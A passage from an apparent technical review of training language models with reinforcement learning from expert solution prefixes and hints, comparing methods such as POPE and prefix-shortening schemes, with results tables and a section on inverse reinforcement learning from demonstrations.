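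The proof appears to leave out a dependence on the horizon H. It applies the performance difference lemma as an average over the expert's states, but the lemma sums over steps. Restoring the sum multiplies the first term by √H and the second by H. For answers of 10,000 tokens, keeping the second term to 0.1 would take on the order of 10¹⁰ completions per update instead of 100, ignoring logarithms.

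The theorem also assumes that some policy in the class reproduces every demonstration exactly. That is plausible for answers the model wrote itself, but it excludes the misspecified case. Setlur and colleagues trained Llama on prefixes written by Qwen, and these worked about as well as Llama's own. The Qwen text was less likely under Llama, but this does not show that Llama could not represent it.

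In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used solutions written by people, which differ more from a model's own reasoning. For each problem, they looked for the shortest prefix from which the model succeeded at least once. They put this prefix in the prompt with an instruction to continue, and trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without prefixes. The 4-billion-parameter model had failed every problem 128 times. The table gives the percentage of these problems the model solved without a prefix after various kinds of training.

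| Training | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Supervised training on the human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| Hard problems, with and without prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| The same, with prefixes added | 14.0 | 36.4 |

Prefixes helped most when the training set included many easy problems. Without prefixes, training mostly improved answers to problems the model could already solve and neglected the hard ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning solved some of these problems (third row), so not all of them were beyond the model's policy class. Qu and colleagues expect prefixes to help less when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

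Qu and colleagues attribute the carry-over to reasoning models' habit of going back over earlier steps. By restating a human prefix in its own words, a model practices reaching the same idea by itself, without having to reproduce the expert's wording. To test this explanation, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the prefix. It then solved more problems with prefixes but fewer without them, because it had become better at continuing from points it could not reach by itself. They offer no formal guarantee and note that human solutions may violate the realizability assumption behind earlier theory.

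### Shortening the prefix

Other systems gradually remove the prefix. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the prefix length to keep the success rate near a target, then shortens the prefix to nothing by the end of training. Without a prefix, the model's accuracy on new problems kept improving after ordinary GRPO's had leveled off. *MOER* (2026) begins with the expert's full reasoning and also shortens it over time. The gap between accuracy with and without a prefix narrowed steadily, partly because a shorter prefix gives less help.

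*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* aims for a success rate of 50%, where a reward of 0 or 1 is most informative. On tasks without prefixes, a 4-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's best training score in 110 steps instead of 211. The saving was proportionally smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model, which needed 282 steps instead of 395.

A high success rate with prefixes can also be misleading. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints and measures how much the learner's correct answers depend on them. It proves that lower dependence implies better transfer to problems without hints. *ADHint* (2025) warns that hinted answers, which succeed more often, can dominate the updates and lead the model to imitate the hints instead of exploring.

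Results also depend on whether one success in several attempts counts as solving a task. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) started agents from prefixes of a teacher's demonstrations in tasks such as cleaning, heating and placing objects. At least one of eight attempts succeeded on 94.5% of the tasks, but the average success rate was 70.3%. Across the paper's three environments, cloning followed by reinforcement learning sometimes had a higher average success rate than this method.

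### Learning the reward from demonstrations

Unlike IRL, none of these prefix methods learns its reward from the demonstrations. IRL would be most useful where no program can check an answer, which is the setting of *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three sources of training signal on tasks where a checker exists. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three language models.

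| Problems | Cloning | Reward learned from demonstrations | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 71.1 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 49.7 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Medical questions (MedReason) | 70.8 | 71.2 | 74.6 |

On grade-school math, the learned reward closed most of the gap between cloning and the checker. On the other two sets it did about as well as cloning, though one model's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 47.2% to 43.3%. These figures are for a sparse reward. A version that gave rewards at intervals during the answer scored 3 to 13 points lower on grade-school math with all three models. The comparison varied the source of the reward but not the starting states, so it does not show whether prefix resets would make IRL more effective.
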